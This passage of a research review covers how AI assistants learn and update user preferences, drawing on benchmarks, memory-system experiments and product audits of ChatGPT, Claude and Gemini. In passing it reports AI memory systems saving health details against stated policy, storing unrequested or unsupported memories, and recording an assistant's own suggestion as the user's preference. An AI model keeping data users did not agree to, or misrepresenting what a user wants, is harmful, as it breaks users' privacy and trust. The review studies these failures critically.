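Liang and colleagues repeated the experiments with other language models. With the newer GPT-4.1 as the household agent, corrections alone gave 81.3% before the change and 77.1% after it, while questions alone still fell from 52.8% to 35.1%. The newer model made better use of corrections, but it still didn't ask when it should have.

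The simulated users were unusually helpful when they corrected the agent. Avery, for example, says, "I changed my previous preference for herbal tea, but now I prefer coffee." The system's prompt for detecting changed preferences lists "but now" as one of the signs of change. A real person might only say "coffee, please", which could mean that her taste has changed or that she feels like coffee today. If the agent replaced its note about tea, it might be overgeneralising from one morning, but if it kept the note, it might bring tea again tomorrow.

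The household users also state the relevant circumstances in their requests, such as being drowsy. Many real users leave out the fact that makes their usual preference wrong, like the doctor with the biopsy report, who didn't mention that she was asking as a patient.

### When asking makes answers worse

An agent that asks more often isn't necessarily better, because it still has to use the answers well. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PrefDisco* with 21 language models on ten sets of questions about mathematics, science, medicine and everyday social situations. They generated 100 simulated people and decided, for each person and question, which features of an answer mattered and how much. The same person might want technical terms when studying for an exam and plain language in a medical emergency.

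Each model answered under three conditions. It either had no information about the person, could ask about preferences for up to five turns, or received the full list of preferences at the start. A language model then graded each relevant feature of the answer out of 5. The total score was the average of these grades, weighted by how much each feature mattered to the person.

Answers written after asking had a lower average score than generic answers in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set (29.0%). Even in the most successful combination, asking achieved only about 40% of the improvement that the model made when given the full list of preferences.

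Li and colleagues suggest that models overcorrect, changing parts of an answer that were already acceptable. This can lower the score, as in an invented example where reassurance counts for 0.7 of a patient's score and plain language for 0.3, and a generic answer gets 3 out of 5 on both. The model asks only about technical terms and learns that the patient wants plain language. Its new answer is short and simple and gets 5 for language, but it omits the reassuring sentences and gets 2 for reassurance. The total is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9, slightly below the generic answer's 3.

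The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to score higher. But when Li and colleagues made them ask a fixed number of questions, asking more improved the fit to the person's preferences on social topics and worsened it on mathematics and science. Simply telling a model to ask more is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Personalisation also made the models less accurate. They answered 65.2% of the questions correctly with no information about the person, 61.8% with the full list of preferences, and 60.1% after asking. Most of the loss occurred even when the models received the preferences in advance, so a static description can also reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell most on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, where it dropped by 12.1 points, but it rose by 5.4 points on common-sense questions. A model that normally solves a problem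 with calculus may make mistakes if it has to find a solution suitable for a beginner.

The models in this experiment, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4, are now far behind the best ones, so the 29.0% failure rate may not hold for current models. Results were already better for Opus 4, which gained from asking on all ten sets of questions.

The simulated people's preferences are also open to doubt. Language models decided which features mattered for each person and question, and three human annotators checked 20 cases. The annotators agreed only moderately, and Li and colleagues report that the language models' choices matched the majority vote 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model being tested could therefore lose points for ignoring a feature that a real person in that situation wouldn't have cared about.

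### Choosing from a fixed set of answers

Feedback can work quickly if the system only has to find the best of a few answers it has already generated. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested a method called UserAlign in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*. It generates 20 texts or 40 images for a request, then shows the user two at a time.

As in Shivaswamy and Joachims' model, an answer y is worth θ·φ(y) to the user, where φ(y) represents the answer's features and θ holds her weights for them. If she prefers y to y′, the method discards every θ that gives y a lower value than y′. For the next comparison, it pairs its current choice with the answer that could beat it by the most under any remaining θ. It stops when no answer could beat the current choice by more than a set amount.

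Assuming the user never chooses wrongly makes this fast, but one careless click can rule out her true taste. If later choices leave no possible θ, the method uses the weights that best fit all her choices.

Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 real people to test UserAlign and a simpler method. Among those who used UserAlign and judged by their own taste, UserAlign's choice of answer to a question about food beat the model's standard answer 79.2% of the time after five comparisons and 85.8% after ten. An answer picked at random from the same 20 answers won 43.8% of the time. For images, UserAlign's choice won 79.8% of the time after ten comparisons and 82.4% after twenty.

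Five comparisons are enough because there are only 20 texts to choose from, and five choices between two options can in principle distinguish 32 possibilities. If none of the 20 suits the user, further comparisons can't help. The method also treats each request separately, so what it learns from a question about dinner doesn't carry over to the next request. A user might be willing to make five comparisons for a piece of artwork, but probably not for every email.

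### When the profile is also the answer key

Most of these experiments are circular in the same way as PersonaMem-v2, because the written profile supplies both the user's preferences and the correct answers. A system that learns from feedback can at best recover the profile, so it cannot beat a complete and accurate description. When Gao and colleagues put the assigned preference in the prompt, the output needed far less editing than with any learning method. Li and colleagues use the result with the full list of preferences as their upper limit.

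Because of this circularity, these experiments can't test whether corrections help when people describe themselves wrongly, which is one of the main reasons for wanting corrections. A simulated user given the written rule that email addresses end in ".com or co.uk" would probably have rejected the ".edu" address that the real participant accepted, and the experiment would have counted the rule as correct.

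In *T-POP*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose between answers on behalf of users who each had one of four preferences, such as "concise" or "uplifting". After many choices, a successful system has learned something the user could have typed in one word. Such a test is useful for comparing learning methods, but it can't show that choices reveal more than a description would. This limitation is most obvious when the user's profile is very short, as it is here.

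Most of these simulated users are also more cooperative than real ones. They answer truthfully, don't forget what they want, and correct every mistake without effort. The success rates of almost 70% after a change of household profile depend on this cooperation. The agent's failure to ask about an outdated note results from its own rule for when to ask, so it is more likely than those success rates to carry over to real people.

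Some simulated conditions, however, are harsher than real life. The household profiles change completely overnight, whereas a real person who switches from tea to coffee usually keeps most of her other habits. With such a person, memory would remain useful for most requests, and an agent that never asked again would lose less. The simulated people in *PrefDisco* answer only the exact question asked, while a real patient might mention unprompted that she is frightened. The comparison of real and simulated PRISM participants showed that simulated users can also reproduce group averages while misjudging individuals, so the errors don't all go in one direction.

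Half of the participants in the UserAlign experiment played a short written persona instead of following their own taste, which gives some idea of how much an assigned profile helps. At the end of the session, UserAlign's choice won 89.2% of the time for food and 90.0% for images in this group, compared with 85.8% and 82.4% among people judging for themselves. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the differences could be chance. The simpler method, which picked its comparisons at random, showed no consistent difference between the groups. If the effect is real, people may choose more consistently when they can reread a persona, which would particularly help a method that treats every choice as free of error.

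## Tests of whether systems notice that a preference has changed

In experiments with simulated users, the experimenter decides when preferences change. Liang and colleagues, for example, gave all their household users new profiles at the same moment. To find out how often real preferences change, researchers have to ask the same people repeatedly. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) did this with 160 people over 13 weeks in *HorizonBench*, then used the results to build a test of whether language models notice when a user's preferences have changed.

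### How far people's preferences move

The participants completed seven surveys, spaced about two weeks apart, and gave 83,024 ratings in all. In each survey they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as their liking for spicy food or competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six preferences again.

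Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, which is enough to turn mild dislike into clear liking. By that measure, 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings changed preferences. The figure depends heavily on the threshold:

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events that changed preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
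| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

It isn't clear how many of these changes came from the events. People often give a different rating the second time for no lasting reason, such as inattention or a passing mood. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of jumping three points for such reasons, about 18% of events would meet the definition even if nobody's preferences had changed. Participants whose plans were cancelled would be a useful comparison, because they also rated their six preferences twice but without the experience in between. Li and colleagues excluded cancelled and postponed events from the calculation and give no rate for them. Their sample is also unusual, since 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

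Most preferences appear to change little after most events, even if the data are taken at face value. In the events that met the definition, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings changed by three points or more. These ratings make up less than 8% of all ratings linked to events, although isolated large changes in other events would raise that share. Participants chose preferences that they thought the event might affect, so their other preferences probably changed less. The result is therefore compatible with how little the PRISM participants' general wishes about AI changed over two years.

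### Passing states and lasting changes

A person can also want something different today without having changed. Psychologists call the stable part of someone's behaviour a trait and a momentary departure from it a state. A panicked student writing to a professor may need reassurance first, but on a confident day the same student wants to get straight to the question.

According to *Personas Are Not People* (2026), personality research finds that most of the variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within the same person, from one moment to the next. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, looked for the same pattern in writing. They took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different forum, and scored them for 26 characteristics, from neuroticism to attitudes to gambling. Then they calculated

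stable share = variation between people / (variation between people + variation within people).

Stable differences between people accounted for 26 to 28% of the variation, depending on the scoring method. The other 72 to 74% was variation between posts by the same person. Harry and colleagues conclude that a person's state at the time matters two to three times as much as their stable traits.

That conclusion is too strong, because variation within people also includes errors in the scores. If scoring error made up 60% of all the variation, states would account for only 14%, about half as much as traits. Large errors are likely, since GPT-4o, not the Reddit users, answered the questionnaires. It answered as if it were each post's author, using features that two tools had extracted from the text. For the same characteristic, scores based on one tool had an average correlation of only 0.06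 with those based on the other.

Harry and colleagues reply that the two methods gave each post a similar overall profile, with an average correlation of 0.71, and that the stable share varied little across the 26 characteristics. But two methods will produce similar profiles if both score nearly everyone higher on kindness than on gambling, and a constant amount of scoring error would also make the shares similar. The study is decent evidence that people express themselves differently in different settings, but it doesn't reliably separate state from trait. It also measured psychological expression rather than what people want from an assistant.

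The distinction still matters for a system deciding whether to update its record of a user. Suppose someone who has always liked encouragement through stories asks for a practical plan today. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a lasting change, that a changed user would ask for a plan 90% of the time, and that an unchanged user would do so 20% of the time because of a mood or a deadline. After one request, the probability of a lasting change is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or one in three. A system that rewrote its record at once would be wrong twice as often as it was right. After a second request on an unrelated day, the probability rises to 0.69.

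### One question with an outdated answer

Early tests of personalisation kept preferences fixed. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, had a user state a preference, such as disliking jazz, and later ask a question that a standard answer would get wrong, such as what to do in New Orleans. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most models of the time respected the preference in fewer than 10% of cases. In a small additional test, the user stated two conflicting preferences, and models followed the later one better than when she had stated only that one. But she had stated both, so the models didn't have to infer that anything had changed. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, found that models do worse when users only hint at what they like, but the simulated users' preferences also stayed fixed.

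In *HorizonBench*, preferences change because of life events, and the user mentions the event without saying what she now prefers. The benchmark has 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations that average about 163,000 tokens, roughly the length of a 400-page book. Language models generated the users, the events and the new preferences. Human data determined only how often events change preferences and by how much.

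One of these users is Mei Ling Chen, who runs a restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September she talks to the assistant about a breakup, responds warmly to its stories and images, and asks it to continue in that style. Several events follow over the next two months, including a fire at the restaurant and a national heritage award, and the generator changes her preferred support from storytelling to step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate about the future of her block, she asks for a "confidence jolt", and the model must choose among five replies. The correct one gives her three steps for the debate. Another tells a story, as she would have liked in September, and the other three offer reflective questions, quick tips and sympathy.

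A real restaurant owner might want stories more than ever after a fire. To check that the intended answers made sense, Li and colleagues took 60 of the questions and showed three annotators the old preference and what the user had said about the event. The annotators chose from five possible preferences, and a majority picked the intended one in 87% of cases. Readers can evidently guess the intended preference, but this doesn't show that events change real people's preferences in the same way.

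### What the models chose

Li and colleagues tested 25 models on 4,245 questions, 59% of them about preferences that had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

The scores are this low partly because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without access to the earlier conversations, which left 9.4% of the 45,006 candidates. The correct reply is therefore usually one that a model wouldn't choose for a stranger. When they also included questions that only three or four of the five models got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The scores on the selected questions are a poor measure of how often an assistant would misjudge its users in ordinary conversation.

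Two other measures show that change accounts for only a modest part of the difficulty. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies. That is roughly three extra outdated answers per 100 questions, since average accuracy on these questions was about 25%. The models were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. All 25 models showed this gap, so it is unlikely to be chance, but they also got most questions about unchanged preferences wrong.

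The preference for outdated replies varied greatly with the model that generated the conversations. It was 38.2% for questions from o3, 25.7% for those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those from Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash generated over half of the questions, and on those the models chose the outdated reply no more often than expected. The accuracy gap was similar for all three generators, at 2.5 to 2.9 points, and is the more dependable of the two results.

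The gap grew to 5.7 points when Li and colleagues generated shorter histories in which the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, so long histories don't explain the problem. The models also didn't reliably do better when the user acted on her new preference in later conversations. She expressed the new preference more often than the old one in about two-thirds of the histories, but in the conversations from o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models did worse on those histories than on the ones where the old preference came up more often.

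### The effect of saying it outright

Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences, this time varying what the models read. One version contained only the relevant conversations: those expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. This cut the typical history from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. Another version added a sentence in which the user said that her preference had changed after the event and stated her new one. In a third, each model read the relevant conversations, took notes with an instruction to record any changed preferences, and answered from the notes.

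| What the model used | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Its own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing everything irrelevant from the history didn't help either model, so their failures didn't come from losing the evidence in a long history. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon. Taking notes made both models worse. With notes, they chose the outdated preference in 31.5% and 35.0% of all answers, more often than Argon and slightly less often than Astra had when reading the conversations directly.

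An added sentence might help just by drawing attention to the event. To check this, Li and colleagues put an irrelevant remark in the same place, about the user finally clearing out her email inbox. Astra's accuracy didn't improve, but Argon's rose by 4.6 points, so the information in the statement may have added only five or six points to Argon's accuracy. The statement's effect on Astra is much more convincing, and a paraphrase that didn't name the new preference still raised Astra's accuracy by 16.9 points.

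Even after the user had stated the change, Astra was wrong about half the time. Some of the replies may not have expressed the intended preference clearly, since Astra identified it in 82% of them when it read them one at a time. Astra may also have kept choosing the kind of reply it would give anyone, and the questions had been selected so that this kind of reply was wrong. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests whether assistants learn how users like to be helped, also reports that models often kept to their default way of interacting even when their memory contained the right preference. The theoretical bound of one mistake per change assumes that the system follows a correction perfectly, which these results give little reason to expect.

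### Why a search misses the event

An assistant with months of conversations usually searches them for passages related to the current request. Li and colleagues tried four ways of choosing ten earlier turns: a search for shared words, two searches that compared numerical representations of meaning, and taking the most recent turns. All five models they tested were less accurate with any of these selections than with the full history. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%.

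The word search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of the questions, while ten turns drawn at random would have found it for 22.1%. When Mei Ling asks for a boost before a debate, a search for similar passages finds her earlier requests for emotional support, including the ones where she enjoyed stories. The conversation about the fire contains nothing about how she likes the assistant to talk to her, so it doesn't look relevant. Building a memory as conversations arrive didn't help much either. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0, a widely used memory system, compared with 19.3% when it read everything.

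A correction such as "no more stories, just tell me what to do" avoids both difficulties. It contains both the old preference and the new one, so a search for either can find it, and the model doesn't have to work out what a fire implies about someone's taste in encouragement. Li and colleagues' added sentence was even more explicit, because it included the event, the preference and its new value. The user also volunteered it, rather than saying it in response to a mistake. The experiment therefore shows the value of the information in a good correction, but not how often users would provide it.

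A system could also treat a life event as a reason to ask. In the human data, most ratings changed little after an event, even though people had chosen preferences they thought it might affect. Keeping the old preference would therefore usually be a better guess than assuming it had changed. Asking "would you like a plan this time, or a story?" is a small burden compared with wrongly replacing a preference or wrongly keeping one, provided the system waits until the answer matters.

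### Recognising a change without acting on it

Some changes can be inferred from common sense, whatever the user's personality. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 invented scenarios built around such changes. In some, a later remark concerns the same fact as an earlier one, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work every day says she has broken her leg, which makes her old commute unsuitable for now.

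Each scenario comes with three tests. The first asks directly whether the old information still holds. The second makes a request that wrongly assumes it does, such as asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that mentions neither the old information nor the change, such as asking for help with this week's commute. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models, with an overall score of 55.2%:

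| Test | Same fact | Knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% |
| Request with a false assumption | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% |

Gemini usually identified the change when asked about it, but accepted an outdated assumption when the request contained one. This matters for personalisation because users often refer to their own habits, and a system that stores preferences may build the same outdated assumptions into its own prompts. Asking a model whether a preference has changed is therefore a poor test of whether it will act on the change.

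Chao and colleagues found a similar gap in LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested, which ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini. In the first two tests, it retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time, but it had rarely revised its older memories. When the new information first arrived, its search found the conflicting old entry in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update. Both entries then stayed in memory, and the old one usually ranked first in later searches.

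To fix this, Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, a prototype that checks for conflicts when it stores new information. It marks old entries as outdated and looks for knock-on effects; if a user breaks a leg, for example, it reviews its entries about commuting. The same small model scored 68.0% overall with CUPMEM and 8.7% without it. CUPMEM resisted more than three-quarters of the false assumptions but handled only 32% to 43% of ordinary requests correctly, so keeping the memory up to date didn't ensure that the answers used it.

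Some of the scenarios reward conclusions that a careful assistant shouldn't draw. In one, a user who has become used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in her boot and complains of relentless dry heat. The benchmark counts this as evidence that she no longer lives in Portland, but she could be on holiday. Language models wrote the scenarios and experts reviewed them, but the test still penalises an assistant that would rather ask whether she has moved.

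### Mistaking an old preference for a new one

Systems can also treat a preference as changed when it has not. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,200 artificial conversations about meals, music and ways of learning. In one, a user says she learns best visually and later says she prefers reading. In half of the conversations, the user mentions an old choice again shortly before the model has to name the current one. A program assigned all the preferences and tracked which was current.

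| Late mention of the old choice | Qwen2.5-7B gives an old choice | GPT-4o gives an old choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original, ambiguous wording | 84.8% | 19.0% |
| Wording that marks it as past | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Neutral text instead of the mention | 17.0% | 2.8% |

With the original wording, these answers aren't clearly mistakes, because a user who brings up visual learning again may have gone back to it, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The errors that remain after the user says the choice is "no longer current" are real. In a separate comparison, Guo and colleagues kept the "no longer current" wording and moved the mention closer to the question. Qwen's rate of old answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave none in either position. A weaker model may therefore treat a late mention as an update even when the user has said it isn't one.

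When Qwen answered with an old preference, its internal state still contained information about the current one. A simple classifier that read that state assigned the current preference an average probability of 84.8%. Guo and colleagues trace the errors partly to attention, the weights that set how much each earlier word influences the answer. In their simplified model, the chance of copying a value equals its share of the attention. If the current value gets four times as much attention as each old one, its share falls from 80% with one old value to 50% with four and 25% with twelve, so each additional change makes the current value less likely to be copied, even though it is still in the text.

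Stronger models have largely overcome the simple version of this problem. In a test with 256 outdated values, GPT-4o gave an outdated one for 32 of 36 questions even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly. On a harder test, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 9 of 40 questions about warehouse and software logs in which each of 2,048 operations could depend on earlier ones. It answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the current state. These logs are very different from an ordinary conversation about tastes, but the results suggest that a clear statement of what is currently true is easier to use than a full record of changes.

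### Exceptions, withdrawals and suggestions

To avoid both kinds of error, a system has to record how long a correction applies and whether an older preference still holds. *TellOnce* (2026), which stores users' corrections to coding assistants as rules, relies on the user's wording. "Be detailed this time" affects only the current task, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes the stored rule. The user's original words must support each change to the rules. This approach works only when people say how long a correction should last.

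When users don't say that a preference has changed, their behaviour over time can help show it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) treats a short burst of interest as temporary unless later behaviour confirms it, and lets an older preference fade when the user stops acting on it. Its best system, GPT-5.5 with a text memory, scored 79.9% on tracking changed preferences but still relied on an outdated one 25.7% of the time. A system that waits for evidence that a change is real also keeps making the same mistake in the meantime.

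Adding new preferences to a list without removing old ones can be worse than remembering nothing. In *TEPA* (2026), a system that did this succeeded 13.8% of the time after users' preferences had completely reversed, compared with 83.7% for a system with no memory. The old preferences still matched the topic, so searches kept returning them. *TEPA*'s own system tests new preferences before adopting them and withdraws the ones they replace. With both steps, it did about as well as the system with no memory, which suggests that recent feedback alone was enough for that task.

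Sometimes, though, it is better to keep a record of an old preference than to delete it. *HabitusMem* (2026) keeps withdrawn preferences but marks them as retracted. In one of its examples, the wrong options all appeal, in different words, to a preference the user has given up. The agent can recognise and avoid them only because it has a record of the retraction. For Mei Ling, an entry recording that she no longer likes stories would be more useful than one recording only that she likes plans, because it would also rule out a plan told as a story.

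A memory system can also record preferences that the user never had. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested what happens after an assistant proposes an arrangement to a simulated user, such as always registering her for classes in person. LangMem, a system for storing memories, recorded the proposal as a general preference in 79% of its retained memories when the user went along without explicitly agreeing, and in 77% when she never took up the proposal. Two other systems rarely made this mistake when acceptance was only implied. When a system does make it, the assistant's suggestion becomes part of the user's profile, and she may not find out until the assistant acts on it.

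*Why Bother Me Again?* compared four memory systems. One that stored preferences in files was better at capturing changes, but it still applied preferences outside the contexts they were meant for. The systems that relied on search did no better than a system with no memory, in part because they sometimes stored the right preference but failed to retrieve it when it was relevant.

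## What is seen in products that people use

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all learn about their users from both descriptions and feedback. Each lets users write down what it should know about them, builds its own record from their conversations, and lets them change that record. The preferences here belong to real people, but company help pages only describe how the features should work. Judging how well they work also requires audits and conversation logs.

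### Instructions, memories and controls

In ChatGPT, the static description is a set of custom instructions, in which users say what the assistant should know and how it should respond. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes these from saved memories, which are details users asked ChatGPT to keep or that it saved on its own. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The newest version continually updates a broad summary of the user instead of relying on a list of separate memories. Users can type a correction into the summary or highlight a passage to correct it. But the summary can omit things that ChatGPT still uses, and details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what seems helpful. OpenAI therefore recommends a saved memory for anything that must last.

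Claude divides its memory into topics and writes them during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version, which some business customers still have, summarises chats once a day. The user can open a topic to edit or delete it, or tell Claude what to change. Claude saves nothing about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user allows it.

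Gemini has standing instructions too, which Google used to call "saved info". The examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Don’t forget that I’m an English teacher". Only the recipe example states a preference. Gemini also learns from past chats. 9to5Google (2026) reported that this feature reached free users outside Europe in February 2026.

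In November 2026 Google began releasing an editable memory summary. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts what Gemini has gathered into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit the details directly and view a history of changes. Officially the feature is for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country.

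An editable summary lets people correct the system's model of them before it causes a bad answer. It helps them find false entries more than missing ones. In the experiment by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, people who had just described their tastes overestimated how much they had covered, and people reading a summary of themselves may also overestimate how much it covers.

Users can also move a description from one assistant to another. Google's *Make the switch* instructs the user to paste a prompt into her old assistant, which writes a summary of her preferences, and then to copy the summary into Gemini. This turns months of feedback into a static description. Unless the summary labels the old assistant's guesses, Gemini can't distinguish them from what the user said herself.

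### One correction on its way to the next session

Suppose the doctor has written "doctor, likes concise answers" in her instructions. After the unhelpful answer about her biopsy, she tells the assistant, "When it's about my own health, take me through it slowly." For the rest of that conversation, the assistant can read her words directly. A new conversation will reflect them only if the assistant saves the correction accurately and uses it at the right time.

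The product may never save the user's correction. Temporary chats in ChatGPT and incognito chats in Claude add nothing to memory, and even in ordinary chats ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail. Under its default settings, Claude may decline to save the correction because it concerns her health, although it shows a notice the first time this happens and offers to change the setting. This protects her privacy, but it can also leave out the condition that makes her preference different.

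If the assistant does save the correction, it may overgeneralise it to "prefers slow, detailed explanations". Each of Claude's projects has a separate memory, so if she made the correction in a project, it would stay there. Her original instruction also remains unless she edits it, so the model could receive her next biopsy question with both a general request for concise answers and a narrower request for slow ones.

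Finally, the assistant has to use what it saved. ChatGPT looks for personal context only when this seems likely to improve a response, and the tests of changed preferences showed that a search can easily miss the relevant conversation. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources it used below an answer, which could help the doctor find out what went wrong, though OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete.

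Removing information can take more work than adding it. In ChatGPT, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from, along with any copies in files or connected apps. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option only reduces future references. Deleting a chat in Claude does not delete the memories that came from it. Deleting a chat in Gemini stops Gemini from using it for personalisation, but Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says changes in a connected app may take days to have an effect.

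In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, the journalist Ellis (2026) tried one such deletion by telling Gemini to remove the fact that she had two cats. Afterwards Gemini couldn't state how many cats she had, but it retained the fact that she had changed something about cats. Such a trace leaks information if the user wants the fact kept private, but it can be useful for a preference, since *HabitusMem* found that a record of a retraction helps an agent avoid the old choice. The test covered one fact and one user, and a missing fact is much easier to check than a change in how an assistant explains things.

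### What ChatGPT had saved about 80 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users to find out what such memories contain. The users had requested their own data under European data protection law and donated it for research. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of them, in conversations containing 22,971 user messages.

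Of the memories, 84 (4%) followed an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "forget", so they may have missed some, especially as 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Even if they missed several times as many as they found, ChatGPT saved most memories without being asked.

That doesn't mean that it made most of them up. GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's history, and rated the support for it as follows:

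| Support in the user's history | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two of the researchers checked 50 memories and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some of the low ratings were undeserved, because ChatGPT had taken the information from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others were for memories that went beyond what the user had said. For example, one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the request could have been for a friend's party.

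Dash and colleagues emphasise a higher figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that also occur in the user's history. It is a weak test, because a false statement can consist entirely of words from that history. The history also included earlier memories, so an old mistake could raise the score of a new one. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

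A faithful memory can also be useless or out of place. One memory rated "directly stated" records that the user removed the Senate's power to dissolve the House in a model of a government. Another, rated weakly supported, records a new occupation for someone after the user asked ChatGPT to make it "more interesting", which sounds like a detail from fiction. The audit checked memories against what people had written, but didn't ask participants whether the memories described them correctly or improved the answers.

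About half of the memories (52%) contained something about the user's state of mind. Of those, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded an emotion. So ChatGPT mostly saved the more durable kind of information, in line with OpenAI's policy. But it also saved health information for 35% of participants, though the policy was not to remember sensitive details unless asked. An assistant that follows such a policy loosely keeps things people didn't expect it to keep, but following it strictly would mean losing the doctor's correction.

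The audit covers the separate entries that ChatGPT wrote with its memory tool. The newer summary combines many sources and changes continually. It is harder to check this way because a sentence in it may not come from any single message.

### How often people correct an assistant

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in two public collections of real conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. They read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, explained how to fix it, or asked for something missing.

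Feedback is very common by this definition. The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations, and so did more than half of the later messages in longer conversations. Positive feedback was rare. These rates are too high for assistants in general, because conversations that end after one answer can't contain feedback, and the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them. The definition is also broad enough to count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a complaint about the first plot, though the user may only have thought of the labels when she saw it.

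People don't express their corrections very clearly. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on whether a message contained feedback was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the exact kind of feedback was 0.60. GPT-4o-mini did much worse. It found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Current models would surely do better, but they would still have to decide whether a rephrased question is a complaint or a new idea.

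Telling a model only that its answer is wrong helps it fix the error, but explaining what is wrong or how to fix it helps more. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using a model to generate both the errors and the user complaints. The small model Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of the errors when told only to improve the answer, 60% when told that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it.

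### Whether models can learn from these corrections

Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about. The model was given either the original answer and the complaint or only the original request. An automatic scorer that was also given only the request preferred the version based on the complaint 19% of the time. When the scorer was given the complaint too, it preferred that version 48% of the time, which is still no better than the version based on the request alone.

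Training on user feedback also gave mixed results. Models that learned from the content of complaints improved on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex questions. Simply rewarding answers that users praised and penalising those they criticised could make a model worse, partly because some of the praise in LMSYS came from people who had persuaded a model to do something harmful.

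Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the problem is the scorers, not the feedback. Their comparison better isolates the effect of the complaint, because both versions of the rewriting model see the original answer and only one sees the complaint. (In the earlier study, the version with the complaint also saw a weak answer, which may have held it back.) On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's problem 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 26% and 53%.

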